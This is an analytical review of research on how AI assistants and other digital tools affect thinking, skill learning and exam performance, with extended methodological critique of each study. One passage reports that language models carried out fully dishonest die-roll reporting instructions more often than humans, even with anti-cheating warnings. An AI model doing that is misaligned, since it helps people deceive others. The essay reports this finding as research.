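*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment that non-users had. If 20% of non-users were impaired, about 9.5% of users would be. In studies that followed people over time, for six years on average, users' rate of cognitive decline was about a quarter lower. These findings count against the idea that relying on digital tools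 damages people's thinking in general.

Technology could produce this pattern by keeping people mentally active and in touch with others. But the pattern would also appear if technology had no protective effect and impairment made computers harder to use. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older adults are impaired, and 40% of the impaired use a computer, compared with 60% of the rest. There would then be 80 impaired and 480 unimpaired users, and 120 impaired and 320 unimpaired non-users. Users would have 0.44 times the odds of impairment that non-users have, almost exactly what the meta-analysis found.

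Following people over time only partly helps separate cause from effect, because a decline can begin years before diagnosis. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that people who stopped shopping online had a faster decline in memory for events. They might have lost a form of mental exercise when they stopped, or they might have stopped because their memory was already failing and they struggled to manage passwords.

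Wealth, education and health could also lead people both to use computers and to stay sharp. The association remained when researchers took such factors into account, but many of the studies did so only partly. In *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), Benge and Scullin count 54 studies, of which 22 adjusted for health and 15 for socioeconomic status. According to PhillyVoice, Sam Gilbert, who co-wrote *Cognitive Offloading*, thinks the most likely explanation is that technology preserves people's abilities and that more able people are also more inclined to use it.

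The meta-analysis is still good evidence that ordinary digital technology doesn't cause widespread mental decline in old age, but it is much weaker evidence about AI assistants. The people in it first used computers as adults, after they had learned to write, calculate and find their way without them. "Technology use" also includes video calls, which don't replace much thinking.

### When skills survived, and how assistants differ

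Skills survived best when people had learned them before they began relying on the tool. Calculators did harm mainly at an age when children were still learning arithmetic. Pilots had learned both to fly by hand and to navigate by radio. They could still fly by hand, but they struggled with radio navigation after years without practice. Judging what to do next seems to need more regular practice than handling the controls.

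A lost skill matters more when someone may have to take over from the machine. Few people would be worse off for forgetting how to find a square root by hand, but a pilot who can't interpret a false airspeed reading may crash. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of Inuit travellers in northern Canada. The most direct GPS route is rarely the best one for them because it is calculated without regard to safety, and a broken device can be deadly if they can't read the wind and snow. These conditions come from comparing very different tools and tests, so they should be treated as reasonable guesses about assistants rather than established laws.

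An AI assistant can take over more of a task than these tools can. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to divide by what. ChatGPT can read the problem, choose the method, do the arithmetic and write the explanation, so the student practises none of these steps unless they choose to. Students may well also rely on ChatGPT to check its own answers, whereas a pilot can check a navigation computer against a chart.

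Assistants also fail less obviously. A working calculator is almost never wrong, and a cockpit normally has alarms for failing instruments. An assistant can give a false answer in the same confident prose as a true one, so its users are roughly in the position of Casner's pilots after the researchers disabled the warnings. Airlines train pilots for failures, but most people who use an assistant have no training in when to doubt it. The pattern from earlier automation fits best where a professional supervises AI on a narrow task, as in AI-assisted colonoscopy, or where a person oversees an agent. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's blog post, applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor agents doing office work.

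Unlike an autopilot, an assistant can also teach the skills it takes over, by explaining a method, setting exercises and pointing out mistakes. The same student might use it as a tutor one day and have it write a whole essay another day, so the number of hours people spend with an assistant is a poor measure of how much practice they have lost.

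## Short experiments on reasoning, persistence and honesty

In several recent experiments, volunteers had to notice for themselves when a chatbot was wrong, much as Casner's pilots had to notice faults without warnings. In others, volunteers lost access to the chatbot partway through a task. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so these experiments can show that the AI caused a difference, which the studies of pilots and GPS users could not. Most sessions lasted less than an hour.

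### Accepting a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. The New Yorker's *Why Smart People Are Stupid* gives the best-known example of the type. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people quickly say that the ball costs ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars,

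x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2x is 0.10 and the ball costs five cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone. Another 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside each question, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation to every answer, so on a question like the bat and ball it might confidently explain why the ball costs ten cents.

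| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Assistant set to be right | 71.0% |
| Assistant set to be wrong | 31.5% |

The assistant raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by about 15 when its answer was wrong. These averages include the slightly less than half of questions for which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

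Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator for one step of a problem that one is still working through. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted 73% of cases as surrender.

That count is probably too high, because it includes people who thought hard about the assistant's wrong answer and found its explanation convincing, as well as people who would have made the same mistake alone. Of 100 typical participants who open the chat and see a wrong answer, about 80 adopt it, but about 54 of the 100 would have got the question wrong anyway, often by giving the same tempting answer. The bad advice therefore reduces the group's correct answers by roughly 26, which is still a lot.

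Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better reasoner can be the best policy. Their own data illustrate this. The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people kept using it in the same way, an assistant that was right with probability p would give them an accuracy of

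31.5% + 39.5% × p

This exceeds 45.8% whenever p is above about 0.36. Ordinary ChatGPT gets questions like these right far more often than that, and the participants had no reason to suspect sabotage. The results show how people respond to an error they have little reason to expect, as when a usually reliable assistant invents a court case.

Confidence rose more than accuracy did, and people who feel sure have less reason to check. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

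In a second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71% of answers right when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. Without the assistant, they got 64% of answers right, compared with 42% in the control group, so the rewards and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general. They averaged 63% with the assistant, which was wrong half the time, so it no longer helped them. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

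People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence were less likely to do so. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments are a clean demonstration of the phenomenon but don't show how people use AI in everyday life. On Knowledge at Wharton, he said outsourcing thought can be good in many cases, but he would not want it in education or health care.

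### Delegating a lie

People can hand over judgement to a machine by accepting its answers, or by letting it do something they would hesitate to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the latter in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, volunteers saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying.

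When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to delegate the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, such as reporting a three whenever the die showed a three, about 75% were honest. When they instead set the machine a general goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

A likely explanation is that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without stating it explicitly. Someone who would feel ashamed to type "report a six when I roll a two" may be comfortable moving a slider towards profit. Some people may also not have thought about how the machine would raise the profit, although in this task it could do so only by misreporting.

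Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for another person or for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from people, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

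The stakes were small, and newer models may respond differently. The experiments didn't test whether people who delegate a lie become less honest in the rest of their lives. The results are most relevant to AI agents, because telling an agent to get the best possible refund gives it a goal much like the one on the slider.

### Working on after the assistant is gone

Shaw and Nave studied people while they had an assistant, but Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured what happened just after people lost it. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments that took about 15 minutes each.

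In Experiment 1, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems. Participants had been told that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their score.

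On the three test problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

This comparison was flawed because the exclusion rules removed many of the weakest people from the control group but few from the AI group. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. A person who was bad at fractions could easily solve three with GPT-5 but might well fail to do so alone. As a result, the researchers dropped 41 of the 163 people in the control group (25%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

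This could greatly affect the result. If the AI group had the same share of people who would have failed alone as the control group, it began with about 48 of them and kept 42. Suppose those 42 solved a tenth of the test problems, and the other 143 people did exactly as well as the remaining control group. The AI group would then average 59%, close to the 57% that Liu and colleagues observed, even if using the AI had no effect.

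Experiment 2 corrected the problem. Before anyone saw the assistant, all 667 participants tried three easy fraction problems, and the researchers dropped those who solved none of them or failed an attention check. This removed 41 people from each group. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems. They removed it when the other group lost the assistant, so that both groups saw their screen change.

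Experiment 3 used reading questions instead of fractions. Each of the 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. The AI group could use GPT-5 for the first five questions but not for the last three. The researchers counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
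|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, corrected | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In Experiment 2, the difference in problems solved was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the difference in skipping could easily be chance (p = 0.24). In the reading experiment, both differences were significant and remained so when the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group. In an average of Experiments 2 and 3, weighted towards the larger one, the AI group solved fewer problems (*d* of about 0.24) and skipped more (*d* of about 0.17). Both effects are small, but they appeared after only about ten minutes with the assistant.

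The solve rate and the skip rate overlap because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In the reading experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 13 percentage points lower and its skip rate was 7 points higher, so skipping could account for as much as half of the gap in correct answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers had made ordinary work feel slow, as the argument about felt difficulty predicts. But they didn't measure what participants expected, and the skipping has other possible explanations. Participants may have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, whereas the control group lost only a sidebar of problems they had already seen. There was also no penalty for skipping, so the result may not apply to students in an exam.

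Practice could also explain the lower scores. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves, and in both fraction experiments one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was a repeat of an earlier one. People who had worked it out themselves would presumably find it easier the second time than people who had copied 11/20 from a sidebar. If so, the AI group may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost any ability.

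At the end of Experiment 2, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant:

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | not stated |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The harm appears only among people who asked for answers. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, which suggests that the answer-seekers were not simply worse at fractions. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who ignored it solved 12 percentage points more problems than the control group, although both groups worked alone. The assistant is unlikely to have caused that difference, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that three easy problems did not reveal.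 The answer-seekers may also have been less motivated from the start.

### Learning something new

Most adults in Liu's experiments had learned fractions years earlier, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something for the first time. They hired 52 programmers who used the language Python regularly but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

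The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, the result that Fan cites. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17% lower, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time talking to the assistant, including one who spent 11 minutes composing questions.

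The control group, which worked without AI, got more practice at fixing errors. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Some of the control group's errors arise only when someone misunderstands how Trio works, and the quiz tested the same ideas.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted them into six styles of use:

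| Style | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

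The people who had the AI write everything saved a few minutes and learned little. Those who had it write the code and then asked how the code worked did best, but there were only two of them. Everyone in the table also chose their own way of using the AI, so that may not be what caused the differences in results.

Shen did this work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Tamkin works there. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it has little to gain from a finding that they hinder learning, and the researchers registered their plans and the quiz's marking scheme in advance. The small sample is the more serious weakness. The programmers also received a flat fee for working as fast as they could, and had no need to use Trio again. They therefore had less reason to read the explanation than a programmer who will depend on a library for the next year.

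When Shen and Tamkin piloted this experiment on their first recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. The researchers then moved to a different platform and recorded participants' screens. Other online experiments could have the same problem. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use other AI tools, but if some in the control group ignored this, their scores on the test problems may have been too high, which would make the assistant look more harmful than it was.

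### Puzzles, and a null result

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, dealt with self-selection by varying the penalty for using help. Their 124 participants solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, then worked alone again. One group had no help in the middle period. The other two could click a button to reveal the correct position of one object, but each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A solved puzzle earned one point. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.

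In the final period, the three groups were about equally accurate, but the group previously offered cheap help took longer. It averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help and 87 for the group offered expensive help. Cheap help therefore seems to have slowed people down, while expensive help did no detectable harm. People offered cheap help had asked for it twice as often on average as those offered expensive help, but the difference was statistically weak. Four in ten of those who could ask for help never did, which makes any effect of the price harder to detect.

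Wu and colleagues also compared people who asked for help with people who didn't. The help-seekers placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final period, and the others placed 3.86. But people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to. After adjusting for ability at the start, Wu and colleagues found no link between how often people asked and how much they improved, but they did find a modest link between improvement and the share of time people spent thinking before they asked. Someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks three questions may therefore learn more than someone who asks one question immediately. That fits what Shen and Tamkin saw, although more motivated people might both think for longer and improve more.

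People who had used help did worse in the final period than their scores in the middle period predicted, while people who hadn't used it did slightly better than predicted. A teacher who judged these participants by their assisted work would have overrated those who used help.

Some experiments find no harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes one by Karny and colleagues (2024), who gave people AI help with a task that required a series of decisions in a changing situation. The help improved performance while people had it, but afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. There may have been no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the losses in fractions and programming occur in every task.

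### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment in this area and also one of the weakest. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while wearing an EEG cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Eighteen wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

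It isn't surprising that people remember less of an essay they wrote with ChatGPT, or that their brains show a different pattern of activity while they write it. That difference during the task doesn't show that ChatGPT has harmed their brains. The claim that the effects persist, which the researchers call "cognitive debt", depends mainly on a fourth session. Only 18 people came back for it, including nine who had previously used ChatGPT and now wrote without it. These nine showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had already written without tools several times in the experiment. But the nine were doing so for the first time, so practice could explain the difference.

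In a critique, Stankovic and colleagues questioned the paper's small sample, EEG analysis and reproducibility, and pointed to inconsistencies in how it reported its findings. The result about quoting is large enough to take seriously, and it supports the modest claim that people learn less from text they didn't compose. The EEG results are not good evidence that ChatGPT harms the brain.

### How long the effects last

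Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Wu and colleagues all tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away. A single short session can't show whether an effect fades quickly or builds up with repeated use. An effect that faded within minutes would matter little, even if it happened every day, but one that built up with each session could eventually do serious damage. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found last for even a few hours.

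Waiting longer before the test would help, but the comparison group also matters. Trattner proposes having people practise with AI, practise alone or do something unrelated, then comparing their scores on new problems after a delay. Suppose that a week later the AI group solves 71% of problems and the people who practised alone solve 77%, the same scores as in Liu's second experiment. If the people who did something unrelated also solve 71%, practising with AI taught nothing but did no harm. If they solve 75%, practising with AI left people worse off than not practising at all.

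None of the three experiments had a group that spent the time on something unrelated. Together they are good evidence that using an assistant can leave people doing somewhat worse immediately afterwards than working alone would, especially when learning something new. They do not show that anyone lost a skill they already had. Bastani and colleagues' trial in high-school mathematics found a similar drop once students lost access to an assistant, so the effect is less likely to be limited to paid volunteers solving problems online.

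## Studies in classrooms and workplaces

Studies in schools and workplaces are better evidence than short experiments of how relying on AI affects people who need the skill they are using it for. Students have exams to pass and doctors have patients to treat, while most volunteers in short experiments have no use for what they learn.

### Practice and exams in a Turkish high school

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave students at a large Turkish high school help from GPT-4 in mathematics lessons. The trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, and the study was published in a journal in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice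 and the exam counted towards grades.

The researchers varied only the practice period. Some classes had their notes and textbook. Others had a laptop with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or with GPT Tutor, which gave hints. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. That line has a slope of 2/3 and parallel lines have the same slope, so the answer is

y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2)

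or 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. A student with GPT Base could ask for the answer and would typically get a full solution. GPT Tutor had instructions to ask first what the student had tried, then to give as little help as would get them moving again. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solution and a list of likely mistakes. If a student gave the slope as 2, it was supposed to point out that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

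| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with the textbook group, practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Because average scores were low, this was a loss of only 5.4 marks out of 100 (*d* of about 0.19), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 mark to 10.

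GPT Tutor had no detectable effect on exam scores, although students who had it scored more than twice as high in practice as students with a textbook.

GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students wrong methods. But Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that students did especially badly on exam problems when GPT Base tended to get the practice versions wrong through faulty reasoning. They also found that its arithmetic errors lowered students' practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students should find bad arithmetic easier to catch. Most students seem to have simply copied the answers. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on problems like these, but that would only give students more reason to copy.

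Students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. This fits the argument that people mistake some of an assistant's ability for their own.

Students took the exam straight after the practice period, so the 17% gap measures what they failed to learn in one lesson, not the loss of a skill they already had. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, by giving hints and by having the right answers, so the trial can't show why it was safer.

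Other tutors with a similar design have done at least as well. Vanzo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, replaced ordinary homework with interactive GPT-4 sessions for students learning English in four high-school classes. The students learned at least as much as their classmates, and one group learned significantly more. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial on Eedi, a mathematics platform that British schools use. Tutoring from LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching, helped students correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did. The trial measured immediate success, and the researchers say longer-term effects would need a different kind of study.

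### Learning about an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested an ordinary chatbot and found a gain. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students in randomly chosen rooms could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on their computers. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

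In the paper's October 2026 revision, students without AI averaged 56.3% on the first test, and students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (*d* = 0.28). A week later the gap was 3.9 points (*d* = 0.21). The gaps were similar in the July version, at 6.7 and 5.1 points. Graders who compared the unaided essays from the second session rated the AI group's 0.24 standard deviations higher.

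On a five-question test, 7.2 points is about a third of a question. Only about 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so. If access made no difference to the rest, it raised users' scores by about 10 points. The gain a week later is less certain. A simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations, although adjusting for what students knew at the start would narrow it. In the July version, Contractor and Reyes also reported that students with AI broke the rules more often on the first test. They thought this explained at most a modest part of the gain.

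The task probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish result. The American students needed to understand facts and concepts, such as how CRISPR cuts DNA, and a chatbot can explain those. More than half of the students with access asked it to explain something, while 29% asked it to draft text. The Turkish students needed to carry out a procedure, which takes practice, and GPT Base let them skip the practice by giving them answers such as 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

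Contractor and Reyes suggest that AI also freed students to spend more time reading. Those with access spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time writing and 4.4 points more reading and searching. But each change amounts to less than two minutes of a 35-minute session, so better explanations seem more likely to have produced most of the gain.

How students used the AI may matter too. The researchers used the chat logs to class 61% of AI users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. Students who had it do the work handed in better essays in the first session, but lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Students who worked with it still did better than the control group on the second test.

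This fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's recordings of programmers, but it is weak evidence. If half the students had access, 9% of the AI users is about seven people. In the July version, the researchers put 49% of users in the first category and 32% in the second, so the split depends heavily on how they sort the chats. Students also chose how to use the AI, as in the earlier experiments.

### When students can stop early

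The American students had to stay in the room for most of an hour, so they had no reason to finish early. At home, a student with an assistant can finish sooner and do something else.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. He randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT, while the rest could use books, articles and search engines. Forty-five days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the questions right, compared with 68.5% for the others (*d* = 0.68).

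The ChatGPT group had studied for an average of 3.2 hours and the other group for 5.8. When Barcaui compared students with equal study time, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. Shorter study therefore seems to explain a good part of the gap, and less learning per hour could explain the rest. But this adjustment can't reliably separate the two effects, because students who spent six hours on the presentation despite having ChatGPT may have been unusually keen or confused.

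Barcaui's data can't support his further claim that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, because nobody tested the students just after they had studied. The ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place and then forgotten at the same rate. Each student had presented on only one topic, but the test covered all of them, so many of the questions were probably about material they had not prepared. Nearly three in ten students missed the test, in about equal numbers from each group. Barcaui also did not check whether the comparison group had avoided AI. If some of them used it, the true effect could be larger than the one he found.

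The Brazilian and American results are therefore compatible. Students who use an assistant can learn more per hour but less overall if they study for fewer hours.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Long experiments are difficult to run in schools because it's hard to stop one group of teenagers from using AI for two years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, instead used up to 30 months of school records of homework and exam results for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when, if ever, they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, mostly through Chinese assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

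Six months after students started, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

These percentages are shares of the average score among students who had not started using AI. If that average is 50 marks out of 100, a 20% loss is 10 marks, not 20. The percentages don't measure changes in class rank.

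The fall is 1.4 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the county to about the 8th percentile. The figure is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. Students differ less in these averages than in any one subject, because their good and bad subjects partly cancel out. In mathematics alone, the fall was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations. That would take a middle-ranking student to about the 20th percentile, which is still a very large effect in education.

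In standard deviations, the Chinese loss in mathematics is more than four times as large as the loss in Turkey. Exam scores in Turkey fell by 17%, but the exam was hard and scores varied widely, so 17% of the average was only 0.19 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues say their effect is similar in size to the Turkish one, but this is true only of the percentages.

#### How the study separates cause from coincidence

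Students chose when to start using AI, so simply comparing users with non-users could mislead. Strömberg and colleagues compared changes instead, a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (never-users after − never-users before)

If students who start using AI go from 100 to 81, while students who never use it go from 100 to 101 over the same months, the estimated effect is −19 − 1, or −20. This calculation removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as richer parents, and anything that affects both groups equally, such as a hard exam in March.

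The method works only if, without AI, the users' scores would have followed the same path as the never-users' scores. The two groups' averages were almost identical and moved together in the ten months before students started using AI, which gives some support to this assumption. But a student might lose interest in school in October and start using AI for homework that month as a result. Any fall in marks caused by the loss of interest would then look like an effect of AI.

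Strömberg and colleagues reply that very few students lose interest so completely. Among students who weren't using AI, only five had their average fall by more than 20% over six months. This is a strong reply, because a hidden cause of large falls would have had to affect AI users and almost nobody else. They also found similar losses on countywide exams, which rules out the explanation that teachers in classes with many AI users had changed their own tests.

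The size of the effect is still puzzling, because the time students saved on homework was only 5 or 6% of their weekly study time. The researchers suggest that homework is an especially useful kind of practice, and that students who handed it to AI probably did the same with other work. The starting dates may also be unreliable, because students reported them from memory, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they did. Errors in the dates should blur the timing of the decline and make some students seem to decline before they started using AI. There was no sign of this, which suggests that the dates were surprisingly accurate.

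Losses were larger among heavier users, at about 5% for those who used AI for up to an hour a week and about 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. The loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. The researchers think students or teachers may have been adapting.

#### Entrance exams

The most widely reported finding is that students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the university entrance exam. On average, AI users as a whole scored 7% lower on each.

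Strömberg and colleagues conclude that the damage takes about two years to appear in full, because the entrance exams cover several years of material. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of it. That is plausible, but the researchers compared students who took the exams in June 2025 and had started using AI at different times, rather than tracking the same students' scores over two years.

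Students who had used AI for two years by then must have started by June 2023. Few students in the county used it then, ChatGPT was blocked in mainland China, and Doubao didn't yet exist. Students who got access that early may have differed from others in ways that also affected their results. The researchers checked whether starting early merely reflected family background or which class a student was in, and got similar estimates of 23% and 14%. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than the evidence from monthly exams. Since the province sets and marks the entrance exams, a comparison with counties where AI spread later would be a useful test.

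#### Students who kept working

Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took under 50 minutes on average to finish their homework. Hardly any non-users were that fast. These students got high marks for homework but low marks in exams. AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. These slower users had scored about average before they started using AI, so they don't seem to have been better students to begin with.

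*The Economist* took this as a sign that AI can help students who use it intelligently. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a blog essay hostile to AI in schools, replies that hardly any AI users kept up long hours. Strömberg told its author that only 20 of them ever averaged 75 minutes, each in a single month. This is a fair objection to claims about the most diligent users, but the main comparison concerns students who took 50 to 65 minutes, a larger group. The essay also says that about half of all students had handed over their homework completely to AI, but the paper gives that figure only for those who had used AI for more than five months.

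The comparison suggests that AI did little harm to students who kept doing the work. It doesn't show that making the others spend longer would restore their marks, since a student can leave an assignment open for an hour and still copy the answers. AI tutors that give hints are free or cheap in China, but most students in the county used general assistants that give answers. A tool like GPT Tutor can only help students who are willing to use it when they could easily open ChatGPT or Doubao instead.

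Evidence from the United States is consistent with some of this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) concludes from records of ALEKS, a mathematics platform, that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and what they learn from them. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes a University of California, Berkeley, study of more than 500,000 grades. Since the release of ChatGPT, the share of top grades has risen by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing or programming. Most of the rise came from unsupervised homework, and supervised exams showed no comparable gain. This shows that homework has become a worse guide to what these students know, but not that they learned less.

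### Why most meta-analyses report large benefits

Meta-analyses average the results of many studies. Most meta-analyses of AI in education find that it helps students, often a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Turkey and China.

One reason is that many of the underlying studies score work that students did with the AI. The Turkish trial shows how much this matters:

| | Effect on practice, with AI (*d*) | Effect on exam, without AI (*d*) |
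|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +0.48 | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | +1.26 | −0.01 |

In a meta-analysis, the students' practice scores would count as one medium benefit and one very large one, while their exam scores, the only ones that measure learning, would count as one small harm and one null effect.

Publication bias is another reason. Researchers are more likely to write up striking results, and journals are more likely to accept them. If AI has a true effect of 0.1 and many teams test it, each with two groups of 25 students, about one team in eighteen will find a statistically significant benefit by luck. If only those teams publish, the average published effect will be about 0.67, nearly seven times the true effect. A meta-analysis of the published studies would then give a precise but badly wrong estimate. Bartoš and colleagues (2026) examined 67 meta-analyses of AI in education and found severe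 publication bias. The published averages are therefore too high, though the true effect could still be positive.

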